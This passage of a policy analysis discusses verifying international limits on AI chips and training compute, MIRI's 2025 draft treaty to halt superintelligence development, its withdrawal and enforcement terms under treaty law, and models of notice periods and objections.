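The other two tasks are less affected by a lower limit. One is to keep new chips from leaving the monitored system. Inspectors can follow each chip from the factory whatever the limit is, although a small theft matters more when a few chips are enough to exceed it. The other is to stop anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules. A lower limit makes this more expensive but not impossible, and the operator can cut power to the chips as a last resort.

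The most practical reply to the objection is to track every new chip. Inspectors then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock can't grow, and its chips wear out. Better algorithms will still make that stock more useful over time, so tracking helps the agreement more if states start before they need to.

Harack and colleagues assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread training over many data centres with little loss, and still concluded that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years. But under those assumptions, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, which would cost more and intrude more on ordinary business.

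Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given AI ability from spreading forever. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If the defences take longer than expected, states could slow the fall in the compute needed to reach these abilities by limiting chip production and perhaps large experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues call this option costly. Rules on algorithms would probably be the hardest to check, since a new idea can spread without anyone transferring chips.

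Gan calculates how long a pause can last in a similar process, in which growing stocks of chips steadily shorten the time left to respond to a secret advance. Under the example's assumptions, the two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they also verify that both are doing the same safety research. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start.

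## A draft treaty to halt frontier training, and how a state could leave it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, contains a complete draft treaty. No government has adopted it. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of *superintelligence*, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state could leave the treaty, but on much harder terms than the arms treaties set.

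### Limits on training

The draft limits training by the amount of compute.

| Type of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Scher and colleagues set this limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the ban would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. People could keep using those models, and no government could recall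 the many that are freely available, but developers could no longer retrain them on a large scale.

A developer training in the middle range would have to show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's executive agency. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and the agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

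Under the draft's testing exception, the agency's director-general may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that seems safe. An exempted run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, which is a much better safeguard than Los Alamos had, where only the laboratory's own government approved its small nuclear experiments. But the draft doesn't limit the size of an exempted run, so the exception could still grow if both countries wanted it to.

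### Limits on chips and research

Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, but would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not tell what they were doing. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

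A cap on compute would soon lose its effect if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could match today's runs of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is thought to have been worth about two years of such progress.

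The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on AI chips and on ways of spreading training over many small sites, since both could help a developer evade inspectors. The agency would decide which projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

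To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

### The response to a violation

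A party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition could then demand an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

The coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and probably also a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Both would gather their own intelligence alongside the coalition's, so they might well know about a violation that the council could not confirm.

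In that case, the draft lets a single party with credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. It should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. It must also say publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war despite the promise not to retaliate. Each of the two countries may therefore doubt that the other would strike.

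### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all this at once, and sketch a possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels, confidentially describe their most important AI systems to each other every year, and announce large training runs in advance.
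3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the safety problems, and governments prepare for the effects on jobs and international stability.
6. The world builds superintelligence with the safeguards it has developed.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi endorsed in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. They announced no plan to tell each other about training runs.

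### Withdrawal under the draft

The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice by citing "extraordinary events", as in the nuclear treaties. During the notice period, it would have to help the coalition make sure that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would hand over or permanently disable its registered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still take Protective Actions against it after it left.

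A state could thus leave the treaty but would still be bound by its main prohibition. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties. They want these terms because one state's departure could set off a race.

The weakness is that the state must give up its chips just when it has decided to stop cooperating. If it refuses, the others must again rely on sanctions and force. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger measures a treaty could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Each would worry about what the other had hidden in the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a partial remedy for this kind of distrust. Each side would build its own security processor to the same specification, and a chip would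 lock if the two processors disagreed.

### What the law of treaties allows

The draft has no clause on suspension, so general international law would govern when a party could suspend the treaty. The main rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Omitting the withdrawal clause would therefore make the draft treaty legally harder to leave. Article 57 allows suspension by the same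 two routes, so the parties could suspend an AI treaty at any time if they all agreed.

Article 60 covers suspension after another party's *material breach*, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The victim may suspend or end a treaty that has only two parties. If there are more, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend it between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. That last rule fits AI well because if one country secretly trained a model far above the cap, every other country would have to reconsider its own restraint.

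The procedure is slow, though. Under Article 65, a state must announce its intention and wait three months for objections, unless the matter is especially urgent. If the accused state objects, the two states must look for a peaceful settlement, and formal conciliation becomes available only after another 12 months. A government that thought its rival was months from a dangerous model would surely claim urgency and act at once.

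Article 72 forbids parties to obstruct the treaty's return while it is suspended. If a country used a lawful suspension to train a much more powerful model, its rivals could argue that it had obstructed the treaty's return by making the old cap unacceptable to them. The country could answer that the suspension had released it from the cap. The convention does not settle who would be right.

A state might also claim that circumstances had changed. Article 62 allows this only if the change was unforeseen, affected an essential reason for joining, and radically transformed what the state still had to do. Finke thinks the most likely case is that a country outside the treaty gets a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. But negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that danger, so a state could hardly call it unforeseen. A breakthrough in algorithms would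 also be hard to call unforeseen, because the draft provides for such progress with a procedure for lowering the caps.

### When the limits should end

A state is less likely to leave the treaty if it knows how the limits will end. How they end also affects how much safer they make the world. In one of Gan's scenarios, a two-year pause by both countries reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent in a race to 7 per cent. That assumes the danger ends for everyone once the first country has finished developing advanced AI. If the other country continues its own less careful project, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent. These percentages come from assumptions, not measurements, but they suggest that a pause may achieve little if one side then resumes carelessly.

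Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of AI alignment and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Finke examines this question more systematically, using four criteria for a condition that would raise the training cap:

- *Accuracy*: it shows whether the danger has really passed.
- *Sovereignty*: it leaves states free to act on their own judgement.
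- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- *Precedent*: earlier treaties have used it successfully.

The list is in Finke's order of importance. The table gives the ratings of seven types of condition.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
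| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparing for AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be agreed later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements. Finke's own text even calls the precedent for having no condition low, while the table rates it medium.

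As a condition for lifting the cap, progress in preparing for AI scores best on the most important criterion but is very hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers past an AI system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its condition would have lifted the cap too early.

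Counting incidents is simpler, but a state that wanted to keep the cap could stage some. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence about the safety of the more powerful models that developers would build once the cap rose. A global project would let governments decide together how much to spend on safety, but a country whose participation was essential could keep everyone else under the cap by refusing to join.

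Finke therefore recommends keeping the cap in force and settling the condition later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice.

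The fifth year would be a weak point. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. The agreement would expire without the government having to give notice or name an extraordinary event. Finke suggests that only some of the parties might need to consent to the next phase, which would prevent a small state from doing this. It would not stop the United States or China, whose consent any version would need.

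### Where the four months come from

Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind. It has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap, and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free to resume before it is ready. If it needs *b* months to build and they notice after *d* months, they can afford a notice period of at most

*b* − *d*.

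The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke in effect assumes that members detect construction on the first day, which allows a notice period of four months. If they needed a month to detect it, the notice period could be only three months. The quickest planned data centre of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, will take 12 months to build. A notice period of 11 months would then be short enough, even if members took a month to detect construction.

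Four months' notice is short for a treaty but not unusual. Finke compares it with 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. More than a quarter of them have notice periods of four months or less.

The calculation depends on how high the cap is. Finke assumes one so high that a country would need a large new data centre to reach it. The cap in MIRI's draft is far lower. At the chip speed assumed earlier for inspections, about 240 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in four months. A country could put that many in an existing building, so the members would get no warning from construction.

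### What notice gives each side

In the simple model of the incentive to leave, a party gains an advantage *g* for each month of its head start. If the others need *r* months to respond and have *n* months' notice, its head start is only *r* − *n* months, or nothing if *n* is at least as long as *r*. Leaving openly pays when

*g*(*r* − *n*) > *C*,

where *C* is the cost the others impose.

In the earlier example, the others needed three months to respond, so four months' notice would remove the whole advantage. But they may need longer. If they need eight months, as the United States did before it resumed atmospheric nuclear tests in 1962, the party that leaves has a head start of four months. If that party loses 6 by leaving, it gains overall when each month of the head start is worth 2, but not when each is worth 1.

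A long notice period gives members time to respond when one of them leaves, but it also delays their response to a non-member. The next table compares the two effects. It assumes that members need six months to respond to a departure, and that a non-member builds a data centre in four months and the members notice after one month.

| Notice period | Head start of a member that leaves | Members' delay in answering the outsider |
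|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | None |
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | None | 9 months |

No notice period does well in both columns. But members that agree an outsider is a threat do not have to withdraw, because they can suspend the cap together without notice. A short notice period helps only when one member sees a threat and another refuses to act. This case is narrower than the one Finke describes, which weakens the argument for a four-month notice period.

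A state could use the four-month notice period to prepare by buying chips, putting up buildings and planning its training run without breaking the cap, then start training the day its withdrawal took effect. The other members could prepare too, but the state that leaves chooses the date and may have begun preparing long before announcing it, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by making the state give up its chips during the notice period.

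A notice period matters more to the country that is behind. In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower gave four months' notice, the leader would have 16 months before losing its lead. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, but with the notice period the leader would still have more than eight. If the leader left, the follower would have only four months before the gap began to widen. China would therefore have reason to ask for a longer notice period than the United States would.

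The other members must also be willing to use the notice period to restart their own programmes. Gan finds that a government will do so only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race. In the example, the position is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger come to 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. If racing became more expensive or more dangerous by just over 0.4, the threat would no longer be credible, and the departing state would gain from leaving, however much notice it gave.

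Longer notice also doesn't make cheating less attractive. With the first set of numbers, secret cheating brings an advantage of 5 and open withdrawal after four months brings none. A state that cares only about the lead would cheat unless the others would punish cheating by at least 5 more than open withdrawal. MIRI's draft makes that difference in punishment harder to achieve, because a state that leaves openly already loses its chips.

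### Easy exit and hard exit

States are more willing to join an agreement that they can leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that withdrawal clauses are widespread in treaties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that these clauses insure a state against other members leaving or conditions changing. It adds that a long notice period can also attract members, because it protects them from another member's sudden departure. A treaty can therefore make withdrawal easy while still requiring long notice.

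Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was relatively successful. But a member could end that treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, which Japan did in 1934. The treaty is therefore better evidence for delaying withdrawal than for omitting a withdrawal clause. The Paris Agreement on climate change similarly barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice.

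An AI treaty could copy this by ruling out withdrawal for its first year or two, while inspectors were still finding the chips. Afterwards, its notice period could match the time members would need to restart their own work. This would do more than Finke's four months to deter a state that wanted a head start, and would be less demanding for a departing state than MIRI's terms. It would also make joining riskier for governments that expected their view of AI to change quickly, and some might stay out for that reason.

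### Objections to the treaty

The most immediate objection is that the two governments the treaty needs show no sign of wanting it. Their talks in 2026 produced no limits on training. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing, but expect it to develop once leaders understand the danger. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents therefore put it below 10 per cent, and leaders who agree with them may reasonably think the treaty would require them to give up too much.

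Others doubt that anyone could enforce the treaty. A state could hide chips during the first registration, and Scher and colleagues accept that clusters near the limit of 16 H100s would be hard to find. To expose hidden projects, they rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the many people a large secret project needs. Their argument is more convincing for a project with 10,000 chips than for one with 100.

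Amodei objects to a full stop because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. The treaty would partly answer this by stopping China as well, but only if verification works. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and forgoing useful technology. Some people would prefer to build defences against AI as it improves. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may move faster than defenders, and that some dangers, such as biological weapons, may have no adequate defence.

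The treaty would also give governments new powers to monitor researchers and control computing. The authors take the risk of abuse seriously, but think superintelligence would be worse because it could give enormous power to between one and ten people. This comparison depends on their belief that superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would see the new powers as a certain drawback with only a remote benefit.

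Some critics think the treaty is too weak because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that broke out could move quickly, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they hope inspectors would notice a breakout in time.

That compromise has become riskier since Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025. They thought then that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance AI research, but warned that once models could do so, a treaty would have to control how people used them as well as how developers trained them. In November 2026 METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. A treaty signed now would therefore leave models in use that can help build their successors. Inspectors would have to find out whether a model was doing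 prohibited research or ordinary work, which is much harder than detecting a large training run. Scher and colleagues expected this monitoring to become more expensive, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.
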